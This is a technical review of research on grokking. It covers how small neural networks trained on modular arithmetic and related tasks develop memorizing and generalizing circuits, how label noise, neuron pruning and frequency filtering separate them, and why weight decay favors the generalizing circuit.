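In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis of the two losses on a task other than modular addition. They used a perceptron trained to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. Instead of frequencies, they used "representations", which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to composing their permutations. In modular addition, the rotations of a circle play this role.

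Chughtai and colleagues' main network relied on two representations. The "sign" representation assigns 1 to half of the permutations and −1 to the other half. The "standard" representation assigns a 4 × 4 matrix to each permutation. Excluded loss fell and then rose, restricted loss had begun to fall by the end of circuit formation, and the network generalized during cleanup, as in the experiments with addition. They describe the three phases as partially overlapping.

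The timing of the two representations shows the overlap. The network learned the sign around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Knowing the sign of the answer rules out only half of the 120 possibilities, so a network can learn part of the rule very early and still fail on nearly every unseen pair. In another run, test performance improved in two steps because the network learned different representations at different times.

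Chughtai and colleagues also computed the final losses for seven groups, which are tables with the same kind of algebraic structure as modular addition. In perceptrons, removing the key representations raised the average loss above that of guessing for all seven, and keeping only those representations gave an average loss of 0.007 or less. The results for transformers were less clear. For addition modulo 118, keeping only the key terms raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 0.25, so the selected terms missed something these networks used.

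In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of perceptron and concluded that it sorts permutations into blocks called cosets, such as all those that send 1 to 5, rather than multiplying matrices. They found that most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations, and they could not reproduce the rest. They also proved that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with the representations. The two losses would therefore look much the same under either explanation, so they can show that a structured mechanism has taken over from stored answers, but not which algorithm it uses.

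### Two groups of neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the two mechanisms in different neurons, which requires no assumption about frequencies. Their task was sparse parity. Each input is a string of 40 values, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions. The network must learn these positions from 1,000 random examples, out of about a trillion possible strings.

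Researchers trained a perceptron with 1,000 ReLU neurons, using weight decay. To find out which neurons controlled its answers, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed those with the smallest weights first, looking for the smallest remaining group that gave the same answer as the full network on every input they checked. This group shrank by orders of magnitude at the same time as test accuracy rose from chance to 100%. In five runs, the final group had 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

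These numbers suggest how the final group might work. Three values of 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can compute their product if each responds to one combination. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six neurons, and speculate that the trained networks use something like these two solutions. A solution with four neurons also exists, but training didn't produce it.

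They then traced the final group back through training and compared it with all the other neurons and with a random group of the same size. The average norms of these groups were similar until shortly before the network generalized. At that point the norm of the final group grew rapidly, while that of the other neurons slowly shrank. The final group also began to reproduce the full network's answers on the test set, while the other neurons matched them less and less. The results were similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant positions instead of three.

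Merrill and colleagues selected the final group of neurons for having large weights and matching the full network at the end of training, so its rise to dominance is partly a result of that selection. The timing is more informative, because the selection doesn't require the growth to be sudden or to coincide with the jump in test accuracy.

The experiment is better evidence that one circuit replaced the other than that the two coexisted for long. The neurons of the final group were largely inactive during memorization, whereas the transformer trained on modular addition spent 8,000 epochs with both mechanisms contributing to its answers. Ranking whole neurons would also miss any neuron that contributes to both circuits. The method works well for parity because a few neurons can compute the rule, but the trigonometric algorithm in the transformer used 433 of 512 neurons.

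### The early network is not quite a table

Merrill and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on arithmetic tables and found that it did more than store answers even before it generalized. On division, its accuracy on unseen entries was close to zero until the model generalized. On addition, its accuracy was well above chance much earlier and matched the share of unseen sums whose reversed version (b + a for a + b) was in the training set.

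Unlike Manir and Rupa's perceptron, a transformer is not built to ignore the order of the two numbers. The transformer in this experiment also learned division, where order matters, so it could treat the two numbers differently. On addition, it learned to treat them alike long before it could do the rest of the task.

The memorizing circuit can therefore get some unseen examples right. This early mechanism combines stored answers with the fact that a + b = b + a, which halves the number of answers the network has to store but doesn't help with a sum that is missing from the training set in both orders. When tracking the two mechanisms, the safest baseline for test accuracy is therefore the score of a lookup table that treats a + b and b + a as the same sum.

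### Tracking both mechanisms with wrong answers

All the methods so far start from the finished network. Label noise lets researchers follow the mechanisms without knowing the final algorithm, because the rule and the stored answers disagree on the examples with wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) used this to track language models learning ordinary addition. The researchers gave some training examples wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143, and scored the models on these examples twice, against the wrong answers used in training and against the right ones (here 5485), which the models had never seen.

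Accuracy on the corrected answers rose first, closely matching accuracy on unseen sums, and the model began to learn the wrong answers only later. This is the opposite order from grokking, so memorization does not always come first. The amount of data may explain the difference. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition and found that training and test loss fell together when it saw new examples at every step. When it had only 700 examples, it memorized them first and generalized later.

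A model gives only one answer to each example, so these accuracy curves show which mechanism dominates but not whether the other is still present. Comparing accuracy across different kinds of examples can show whether both are present. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues trained perceptrons with 2,000 hidden neurons on 80% of the addition table modulo 113, with random answers for 10% of the training examples. With a weight decay of 0.0001, accuracy was close to 100% on the correctly labeled training examples, the randomly labeled ones and unseen sums. Neither mechanism could do all of this alone, so the network must contain both.

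Changing the weight decay removed one mechanism or the other. With no weight decay, the network learned every training answer but got none of the unseen sums right. With a weight decay of 0.0005, it generalized and forgot the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

To see what drove the growth of individual neurons, Wang and colleagues split the change in each neuron's norm into two parts. If $\theta_m$ is the list of all weights into and out of neuron m, and L is the cross-entropy loss, then

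$$\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\lVert\theta_m\rVert^2 = -\langle\theta_m,\nabla_m L\rangle - \lambda\lVert\theta_m\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the pull of the training examples and the second is the shrinkage from weight decay. Because L is an average over examples, the first term divides exactly into contributions from correct and wrong examples. Wang and colleagues compared the 100 neurons whose weights were closest to a single wave with the 100 furthest from one. The wave-like neurons grew as accuracy improved, and almost all of their pull came from the correct examples.

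They also defined a "memory score". For each training example, it adds up how strongly the active neurons' output weights favor the example's label over the other answers. In a ReLU network trained on data with 30% wrong labels, the score rose quickly at the start of training and then slowly declined under weight decay. Computing the score requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but a neuron that computes the rule also favors the label of a correctly labeled example, so only the score on the mislabeled examples clearly measures memorization.

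Early in training, the networks in these experiments learned the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu had observed this before, and Wang and colleagues offer an explanation. When two examples share both an input number and an answer, an update on one also raises the logit for the other's answer. This never happens in a correct addition table, because 3 + b has a different answer for every b, but random answers can repeat. With the whole table in training and 10% of the answers random, an example with a random answer shares an input number and an answer with about 2 other examples on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correct example. Following a rule therefore gives correct answers no advantage in the first stage of training.

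A single curve that doesn't separate the two circuits is less useful for showing that both are present. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that Fourier-based measures are needlessly complicated and propose the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers instead. This distance follows test loss closely after the network has fitted its training data. But a falling curve could mean that the generalizing circuit is growing, that the memorizing circuit is fading, or both. The measure also uses the order of the numbers, which the network isn't given and which is part of the rule it has to learn.

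Wang and colleagues come closer to a method that could separate the mechanisms on a new task. For each first number a, they record which second numbers b go with which answers c. In modular addition, this record is a shift by a places, and waves are the patterns that every shift only multiplies by a constant. They applied the same reasoning to XOR, which compares the binary digits of two numbers. The reasoning predicts patterns of 1 and −1 instead of waves, and networks trained on XOR with 64 numbers developed neurons with those patterns.

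In principle, researchers could use such predictions to define restricted and excluded loss before training a network, without reverse-engineering it. But the calculation requires the full answer table, and the theory applies only while the weights are still small. In modular addition, the stored answers are strongest after that period.

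## Can the two circuits be separated in a trained network?

A network can fit wrong training answers only by memorizing them. Label noise therefore keeps the memorizing circuit in place until the end of training, so researchers can try to separate the two circuits in the finished network.

The two circuits are separable if removing one does little damage to the other. Doshi and colleagues separated them by deleting whole neurons. Liu and Lu found that this worked poorly in their networks, and that splitting each neuron's weights by frequency worked much better.

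### A network that must contain both

Doshi and colleagues trained a two-layer perceptron with 500 hidden neurons and a squared activation on half of the addition table modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, which left about 3,060 correct examples and 1,650 wrong ones. Without weight decay, the network learned to reproduce nearly 100% of the training answers, including the wrong ones, and answered nearly 100% of unseen sums correctly.

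A network with only the rule would score about 65% on this training set. Even a lookup table that treated a + b and b + a as the same sum would get only roughly a third of the unseen sums right, because only half of them have their reversed version in the training set, and about a third of those reversed sums have a wrong answer there.

The logits show both mechanisms acting on the same example. When the training set gave a wrong answer for a sum, both that answer and the correct one had high logits, even though the correct answer never appeared with that sum in training. Without weight decay, the wrong answer had the higher logit. With moderate weight decay, the two logits were about equal, and with strong weight decay, the correct answer's logit was much higher.

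The test only works if the architecture can store the wrong answers. Liu and Lu tried a perceptron that uses the same input weights for a and b, so it always gives 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. Random wrong answers usually differ between the two orders, so this network could not fit them all. When Liu and Lu gave both orders the same wrong answer, a wide enough network could fit them all.

### Scoring how periodic a neuron is

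To find the neurons responsible for each mechanism, Doshi and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio (IPR). Physicists devised it to measure how localized a wave is, Gromov applied it to networks trained on modular addition, and He and colleagues still use it in 2026. For a list of weights u with Fourier coefficients $\hat u_k$, it is

$$\text{IPR}(u) = \frac{\sum_k |\hat u_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\hat u_k|^2\right)^2}.$$

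The squared size of a coefficient is the power at that frequency, so the IPR is the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the power. If the power is split equally between n frequencies, the IPR is 1/n. For p = 97 there are 48 frequencies besides the constant term, which gives these values:

| Weights | IPR |
|---|---|
| One pure wave | 1 |
| Two waves of equal strength | 0.5 |
| Half the power in one wave, the rest spread evenly over the other 47 | 0.26 |
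| A single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as in a lookup table | 0.02 |

The table counts k and p − k once because they describe the same wave. Counting them separately would give a pure wave a score of 0.5. Counting them once agrees with *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), which gives the exact solution a score of 1. A hidden neuron has three lists of weights, one for each input and one for the output, and Doshi and colleagues average the three lists' scores.

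In the network that had both memorized and generalized, the neurons' IPR scores fell into two groups, one near the bottom of the scale and the other much higher. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the low-IPR neurons stored the wrong answers and the high-IPR neurons computed the rule.

### Removing neurons

"To Grok or Not to Grok" (Doshi et al., 2023) describes a test in which neurons were deleted one at a time from a network trained on sums, some with wrong answers. The neurons were ranked by inverse participation ratio (IPR), which is higher when a neuron's weights are concentrated on fewer Fourier frequencies. When the neurons with the lowest IPR were deleted first, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers from its training data, while its accuracy on unseen sums and correctly labeled training examples stayed high. Overall training accuracy leveled off at around 65%, the share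 of training answers that were correct.

Removing the neurons with the highest IPR first lowered accuracy on unseen sums, but the network kept the wrong answers it had memorized. It also lost the correctly labeled training examples sooner than the mislabeled ones. The low-IPR neurons evidently did not store every training answer equally well, and the network relied on the rule for many of the correct ones.

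A network trained with moderate weight decay reproduced only some of the wrong answers, and deleting its high-IPR neurons made it reproduce more of them. The additional answers had already been partly stored, but the generalizing circuit had been producing larger logits. This is direct evidence that the two mechanisms compete to determine the output.

The low-IPR neurons also help with the rule, though this doesn't show up in accuracy. In networks with little or no weight decay, Doshi and colleagues found that these neurons helped cancel the unwanted terms that squared activations produce. Removing them left the correct answer with the highest logit but could increase the loss on unseen sums. The two groups of neurons are therefore separable when judged by accuracy, but less so when judged by loss.

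Much of the network was redundant. Doshi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500 to 10,000 neurons and counted how many each network needed to keep generalizing. This number grew more slowly than the width, so they could delete a larger share of the neurons in wider networks.

### From coexistence to forgetting

Doshi and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, the share of wrong answers and the strength of regularization, which means any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They sorted the trained networks into six phases. The training thresholds below are for 35% wrong answers:

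| Phase | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | At least 90% | At least 90% | Learns the rule and most of the wrong answers |
| Partial inversion | At least 90% | 70% to 90% | Learns the rule and some of the wrong answers |
| Full inversion | At least 90% | Below 70% | Learns the rule and ignores the wrong answers |
| Memorization | Below 90% | At least 90% | Stores the training answers without generalizing |
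| Forgetting | Below 90% | Below 90% | Generalizes, then loses what it learned |
| Confusion | Below 90% | Below 90% | Never does well on either set |

"Inversion" means that test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the reverse of the usual order. It happens because the network gives the correct answer to training examples whose labels are wrong. The boundary between partial and full inversion is generally 105% minus the share of wrong labels. The extra five points allow for lucky guesses and random variation.

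With half the table and 35% wrong answers, a weight decay of 0 gave coexistence, 5 gave partial inversion, 15 gave full inversion and 20 gave forgetting. The networks of Wang and colleagues forgot their wrong answers at a weight decay of only 0.0005, but they were trained with a different version of the Adam training method. Wang and colleagues found that AdamW, the version Doshi and colleagues used, needs about 1,000 times as much weight decay for a similar effect.

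Regularization did not stop the network from memorizing at first. The network typically fitted the whole training set and generalized, and only later stopped reproducing the wrong labels it had memorized, which lowered training accuracy from 100% to about 65%. In the forgetting phase, the network went through the same stages, but its weights then kept shrinking until it was guessing on both the training and test sets. Doshi and colleagues saw the forgetting phase only with adaptive optimizers such as Adam, and not in ReLU networks.

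### How regularizers suppress memorization

As weight decay increased, fewer neurons had low IPR and more had high IPR, until almost no memorizing neurons remained in the full inversion phase. Doshi and colleagues describe this as converting memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. But the histograms compare networks after training, so they don't show what happened to any particular neuron.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained perceptrons with squared activations on correct answers and found that weight decay reduced all the input weights of about 47% of the neurons to nearly zero. Removing these neurons did not affect accuracy.

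Dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, also raised the scores. A network of 500 neurons has about ten for each of the 48 frequencies, so the generalizing circuit still works when some of them are off. Stored answers have less redundancy. Too much dropout led to confusion because it left too few neurons to fit the data.

Batch normalization, by contrast, puts each neuron's outputs on a common scale and then multiplies them by a factor that the network learns. In an experiment with 65% of the table and 20% wrong answers, the distribution of IPR scores stayed nearly unchanged, but the network learned smaller factors for low-IPR neurons. The memorizing neurons therefore remained, but their outputs were scaled down. Part of the improvement came from training on small batches of examples, which favored generalization even without normalization.

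Weight decay was more dependable than dropout or batch normalization. In transformers and three-layer ReLU perceptrons, only weight decay produced full inversion, while dropout mostly led to confusion and batch normalization to coexistence. Even in two-layer networks, generalization depended more on regularization when ReLU replaced the squared activation or cross-entropy replaced the squared-error loss.

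### Wrong answers come first

Liu and Lu trained two-layer ReLU perceptrons with cross-entropy loss on half of the addition table modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. The networks had 17 to 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs. At 80% noise, the training set contained about 5,110 wrong answers and only 1,280 correct ones, which covered a tenth of the full table.

Liu and Lu found that, at the very start of training, these networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones under each of several training methods. The gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong, as Wang and colleagues' explanation, based on coinciding answers, predicts. An example with a wrong answer has on average about 1.8 more such coincidences than a correct one when 10% of the answers are wrong, but only 0.4 more when 80% are.

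The effect also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu and Lu trained a network on images of handwritten digits with 5% wrong labels, updating the weights once per pass through the data. After one pass, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. After two, it matched 6.5% and 46.3%. The early lead on wrong labels can thus be very short. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or vanish when training uses small batches, because an update that helps with the wrong labels in one batch seldom helps with those in the next.

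### Filtering frequencies

At high noise, Liu and Lu's networks gave poor answers to unseen sums. To find out whether they had nevertheless learned the rule, Liu and Lu filtered the weights as follows:

1. Take one neuron's output weights, a list of 113 numbers, and split them into waves.
2. Find the strongest frequency.
3. Keep only that frequency in the output weights and in both lists of input weights, with the strength and phase it already has in each.
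4. Put everything removed from the three lists into a second, residual neuron.
5. Repeat for every neuron, then build one network from the filtered neurons and another from the residual ones.

Even at 80% noise, this raised accuracy on unseen sums to nearly 100%, while the residual network kept much of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers. Liu and Lu conclude that the original network had learned the rule but that its stored answers masked it.

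One might suspect that the filter supplies the rule itself, since it turns every neuron into a wave. But waves only add correctly if their phases match, and the filter leaves the phases alone. Swaroop checked this point with a similar method. He trained ReLU perceptrons with 256 neurons on 30% of the table modulo 97, took only the main frequency and the three phases from each neuron, and built a new network from ideal waves. The average accuracy on unseen sums over 15 runs was:

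| Wrong training answers | Trained network | Rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing. The frequencies and phases in the trained weights must therefore contain the rule.

The rule may still have had little influence on the trained network's answers. Swaroop also rebuilt networks from weights saved when training accuracy first reached 99%. When the training data contained no wrong answers, the original networks got almost none of the unseen sums right at this point, but the rebuilt ones got 85% right. He counted periodic neurons at this stage in three runs, and no ReLU neuron met his threshold. Rebuilding gives every wave the same strength, so it can amplify faint waves into a working circuit. When he kept the strengths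 and biases that the network had learned, the rebuilt networks' accuracy at this early stage fell to 55%, but it stayed at 95% for fully trained networks whose training data had 30% wrong answers.

Liu and Lu's filter keeps the learned strengths, so it amplifies less, but it still removes everything that competes with the waves. High accuracy after filtering shows that the network contains a usable version of the rule. Measuring how strongly that version affects the output requires examining the unfiltered network, as Doshi and colleagues did.

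The two parts' outputs don't add up to the original network's output. Suppose the kept weights give a ReLU neuron an input of 2 and the residual weights give it −3. Separately, the two parts output 2 and 0. Together, their input is −1 and the output is 0. The stored answers in the residual weights can switch the neuron off, so the filtered network computes things that the original did not.

The residual also contains part of the generalizing rule. Swaroop found that the input weights of ReLU neurons form nearly a square wave, which jumps between a high and a low value. A square wave of frequency k also contains weaker waves at 3k, 5k and so on, which the filter assigns to the residual. In the widest networks he trained, the waves at 3k and 5k had 22% and 7% of the main wave's strength, which together is about 5% of its power. At least some of what earlier analyses of ReLU networks left unexplained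 is therefore part of the rule. The IPR has the same problem, since a perfect square wave scores about 0.67 instead of 1.

### Why choosing whole neurons recovers less

Liu and Lu also tried to recover the rule by selecting neurons, as Doshi and colleagues had. They ranked the neurons by IPR and added them starting with the highest, keeping the number that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correct sums. They built the memorizing group starting with the lowest-IPR neurons and stopped as soon as it reproduced enough of the wrong answers.

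A second score, neuron strength, requires no knowledge of waves. It multiplies a neuron's largest output weight by the largest activation its input weights could produce, and so estimates how much the neuron could affect a logit. On addition, the two scores ranked neurons similarly and worked about equally well. On modular multiplication, where the weights are not periodic in the ordinary order of the numbers, selecting neurons by IPR brought no noticeable improvement, but selecting them by strength did.

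Selecting neurons improved accuracy on unseen sums, mostly when few training answers were wrong, but by much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons raised accuracy further, but not to the level reached by filtering the whole network, so the discarded neurons must have contained a useful part of the rule.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 400 neurons adds 1 point to the correct answer through its wave, while its residual randomly adds or subtracts 30 points for some wrong answer. The waves add up to 400 points. The residuals partly cancel, so their typical total is 30 × √400 = 600, and the network often gets the sum wrong. Filtering out the residuals removes the 600 points and keeps the 400. Keeping only 100 neurons of average quality leaves 100 points from the waves against 300 from the residuals, a worse ratio than 400 to 600. Selecting neurons helps only if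 some have much smaller residuals than others.

Liu and Lu took their two groups of neurons from opposite ends of one ranking, so the groups could overlap only if their sizes added up to more than the whole network. In wide networks, the groups had no neurons in common. This means that a fraction of the neurons is enough for each job, but not that each neuron does only one job.

### Do the two studies disagree?

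Doshi and colleagues conclude that memorization and generalization are carried out by "distinct and independent sub-networks", but Liu and Lu conclude that the mechanisms "remain deeply entangled at the neuronal level". The two groups studied networks that differed in several ways.

The activation function is one difference, since squaring favors neurons that specialize in a single frequency. But it can't be the whole explanation, because filtering also improved Liu and Lu's networks, which used squared activations and whose accuracy on unseen sums had stopped rising with width. The neurons in those networks must also have mixed the rule with something that interfered with it.

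The amount of noise probably matters more. In Swaroop's ReLU networks trained on correct answers, the neurons fell into two clear groups, and deleting the non-periodic ones changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. As he added wrong answers, more neurons had intermediate scores and the gap between the groups disappeared. Liu and Lu also found fewer high-IPR neurons at higher noise.

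However, the number of wrong answers per neuron is a poor guide to how well a network does on unseen sums. It was about 3.3 both in the network that Doshi and colleagues pruned and in Swaroop's networks with 30% noise, but Doshi's network got nearly every unseen sum right and Swaroop's got almost none. The networks also differed in activation function, loss function, and the share of the table covered by correct training examples, which was about 33% for Doshi's and 21% for Swaroop's.

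The most important difference between the two pruning experiments is what pruning had to achieve. Doshi and colleagues pruned a network whose test accuracy was already close to 100%, so the high-IPR neurons only had to preserve a rule that already controlled the output. Some of the deleted neurons could have carried weak waves unnoticed, because the remaining neurons were enough. Liu and Lu tried to raise a low test accuracy, which requires removing nearly all the interference while keeping as much of the rule as possible. Both results can be right because pruning whole neurons separates the circuits well when the generalizing circuit is strong and the noise is moderate, but poorly when stored answers dominate the output.

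### Neurons and directions

Deleting neurons can only separate mechanisms that use different neurons. Two mechanisms can share neurons and still be separable if each uses a different combination of them. Suppose two neurons have activations x and y, and the network reads the rule from x + y and a stored answer from x − y. Deleting either neuron damages both mechanisms. Replacing both x and y with their average sets x − y to zero and leaves x + y unchanged, which removes the stored answer and keeps the rule.

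Such a combination is called a direction. Frequency filtering uses directions among the weights of a single neuron, where each frequency is a particular pattern across the 113 numbers. By this standard, Liu and Lu's networks are largely separable even at 80% noise. A one-layer transformer was less separable. After Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final matrix, accuracy on unseen sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, but the transformer still gave 36.8% of the wrong answers it had been trained on, down from 100%.

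It is hard to know which directions to keep. For modular addition, researchers chose those corresponding to sine and cosine waves because they already understood the network's algorithm. They lack that knowledge for most tasks, including those that language models learn.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for suitable directions without knowing the algorithm. They trained image classifiers on partly shuffled labels. For each label, they took a layer's outputs on all training images carrying that label, whether or not it was correct, and found the directions that accounted for 99% of the variation. They then assigned each new image to the label whose directions were closest in angle to the layer's output for that image. With one exception, this method was more accurate on test images than the network itself for at least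 one layer of every model. At best, it was 2.9 times as accurate as the network for a small model trained on pictures of clothing, and 2.2 times as accurate for a larger one trained on photographs of objects and animals.

The networks had therefore kept information about the true labels that their final answers did not reflect. But a new classifier built on a layer's outputs may combine that information in ways the network never does. Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the experiment in reverse, using networks trained on correct labels and building the classifier from shuffled ones. In some cases, the classifier reproduced many of the shuffled labels, which the networks could not have memorized because they had not been trained on them.

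## Why does weight decay favor the generalizing circuit?

A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the correct training answers, so training accuracy doesn't explain why a network would move from one to the other. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay, which penalizes large weights, distinguishes between the circuits because they need weights of different sizes to produce the same logits.

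### Logits per unit of norm

Cross-entropy favors larger logits and weight decay favors smaller weights, and the balance between them differs across circuits. If one circuit produces a larger correct logit from the same parameter norm, strengthening it lowers the loss more per unit of added penalty. As this more efficient circuit grows, the other contributes less to lowering the loss, so weight decay shrinks the other circuit.

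Varma and colleagues call this property efficiency: how large a correct logit a circuit produces for a given parameter norm. Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

1. The network can form a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one, and both fit the training data.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

Without the first ingredient, the network has no generalizing circuit to switch to. This happens, for example, when all its training answers are random. Varma and colleagues tested the other two ingredients in a simulation.

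### A simulation with two fixed tables

The simulation uses a fixed table of answers for each circuit rather than neurons, and training adjusts only each table's strength, w<sub>G</sub> for the generalizing table and w<sub>M</sub> for the memorizing one. On a training input, both tables contain the correct answer, which gets a logit of w<sub>G</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>, while the other 112 answers get zero. On a test input, the correct answer gets w<sub>G</sub> and one wrong answer gets w<sub>M</sub>. The simulated network therefore answers test inputs correctly once w<sub>G</sub> exceeds w<sub>M</sub>.

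To control how fast each circuit develops, Varma and colleagues made each circuit's strength the product of two "subweights". The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the other, so a circuit with two small subweights hardly grows at first. One subweight of each circuit started at 0. The other started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and, in the main run, at 0.005 for the generalizing one. After one update, the memorizing circuit was therefore 40,000 times as strong as the other.

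| Run | Norm at strength 1 (generalizing, memorizing) | Starting subweight (generalizing, memorizing) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalizing circuit less efficient | 4, 2 | 0.005, 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | Test loss falls along with training loss |

In the main run, the generalizing circuit became noticeable around step 2,500 and then took over from the memorizing circuit, while the total norm fell. The simulation shows that the three ingredients are enough to produce the curves seen in grokking. It does not show whether real networks have these ingredients, and Varma and colleagues say they chose many details for simplicity rather than realism.

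### How strength divides between the circuits

The simulation also needs a rule for how a circuit's norm grows with its strength. Varma and colleagues took theirs from a perceptron with κ layers, ReLU activations and no biases. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by c multiplies its outputs by c<sup>κ</sup>, so outputs w times as large require weights w<sup>1/κ</sup> times as large. If $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the norms of the two circuits at a strength of 1, the total squared norm is

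$$\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

Varma and colleagues compare the efficiency of circuits by these norms at strength 1, where a lower norm means a more efficient circuit. The ratio of logit to norm would be less convenient because it changes as a circuit grows.

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the sum w<sub>G</sub> + w<sub>M</sub>. For any given sum, the best split is therefore the one with the smallest squared norm. With $P_G$ = 1, $P_M$ = 2 and a total logit of 10, the squared norms are:

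| κ | Memorization alone | Algorithm alone | 8 from the algorithm, 2 from memorization | Cheapest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 80 | 8 and 2 |
| 1.2 | 186 | 46 | 45 | 8.9 and 1.1 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 16 | 10 and 0 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 10.3 | 10 and 0 |

At κ = 1, the weight decay penalty on a circuit grows with the square of the logit it produces. Reducing the algorithm's logit from 10 to 8 lowers the penalty by 36, and getting the missing 2 from memorization adds only 16, so both circuits survive. At κ = 2, the penalty is proportional to the logit. Each point adds 1 if it comes from the algorithm and 4 if it comes from memorization, so the algorithm produces the entire logit. Above κ = 2, each additional point from a circuit adds less than the last, which favors relying on a single circuit even more.

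A theorem in the appendix of the paper by Varma and colleagues confirms this pattern for any number of circuits that give identical logits on the training data. If κ is at least 2, every circuit except the cheapest has zero strength at the minimum. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to

$$P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

At κ = 1 the exponent is −2, which gives the 4-to-1 split in the table. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3 and the split 8 to 1. In the run where the generalizing circuit is less efficient, the same formula gives it a ninth of the total strength. Varma and colleagues say it never grows, but even a ninth would be too little to correct the test answers.

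### From the formula to real networks

Read literally, the theorem predicts that most of the networks in this literature should end up using only one circuit. A two-layer ReLU perceptron without biases has κ = 2, a squared activation raises this to 3, and a transformer multiplies even more sets of weights together. Yet some trained networks use a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained transformers to convergence on different numbers of sums, starting from a network that had already generalized. They compared the part of the correct logit that matched the trigonometric algorithm with the remainder. As the number of training examples grew, the ratio between them rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude, which looks more like the behavior expected for κ below 2. A few networks trained from scratch also stopped at middling test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking.

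Some of this mismatch comes from treating the circuits as separate sets of weights that interact only when their logits are added. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Varma called this "completely unrealistic". He said that a network's norm comes largely from the same weights while it memorizes and after it generalizes, with far more overlap than chance would produce. He thought this was probably because some weights happen to start out large and both circuits use them.

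Real circuits also don't give identical logits on every training example. Varma told Filan that the generalizing circuit is more confident about some sums than others. A network could therefore benefit from memorizing the sums its algorithm is least confident about, even when κ is 2 or above. The assumption of identical logits fails completely with label noise, because only a memorizing circuit can produce the wrong answers.

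A network can also strengthen a circuit by copying it rather than multiplying all its weights. Varma suggested that copying, if the network has room, increases the squared norm less than scaling up does. According to his formula, this is true only for κ below 2. At κ = 1, for example, two copies with strength 5 have a squared norm of 50, compared with 100 for one copy with strength 10. When outputs grow with the cube of the weights, copying increases the squared norm more than scaling up does. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) constructs an exact solution to modular addition and extends it to wider networks by copying neurons. Eight copies with weights half as large give the same output as the original. This halves the largest weight but doubles the squared norm.

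The theorem describes the lowest minimum, which training may not reach. For κ above 2, the formula makes the weight-decay penalty rise extremely steeply as a circuit's strength increases from zero, so a very weak circuit shrinks back to zero even if it would have the smaller penalty at full strength. A generalizing circuit in such a network must therefore get enough initial strength from the random initial weights or from early training, when the loss gradient is still large. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' observation that some neurons shrink towards zero under weight decay.

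If κ is effectively below 2 in real networks, a little memorization should remain even when training data is plentiful. Varma told Filan that this would show up as a small gap between training and test performance, and that such a gap does exist. He proposed predicting the size of the gap from the measured efficiencies of the two circuits, which would test the theory more strictly than the shape of the curves does.

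### Why a table costs more as it grows

The explanation so far depends on the assumption that the generalizing algorithm is more efficient than memorization. Varma and colleagues support this assumption by considering what happens when a training set of D examples gains one more. If the network already answers the new example correctly, it doesn't have to change, and its efficiency stays the same. Otherwise it has to change, and on average the new network can't be more efficient than the old one, because it would then also have been a better solution for the original D examples.

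A memorizing circuit gets almost every new example wrong, so its efficiency should fall as the number of training examples, D, grows, while a generalizing circuit's should stay constant. Memorization is probably more efficient when D is small. The two circuits are then equally efficient at some value of D, called the critical dataset size.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes how the information needed to memorize a training set grows with the number of examples. Storing D random answers, each with V possible values, takes D log<sub>2</sub> V bits. For 3,830 answers between 0 and 112, this is about 26,000 bits. The rule for addition modulo 113 takes the same number of bits to state however many sums are in the training set.

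Bits are not weights, but Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between them. His theorem concerns transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. If K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function, then the smallest squared norm of a network computing it satisfies

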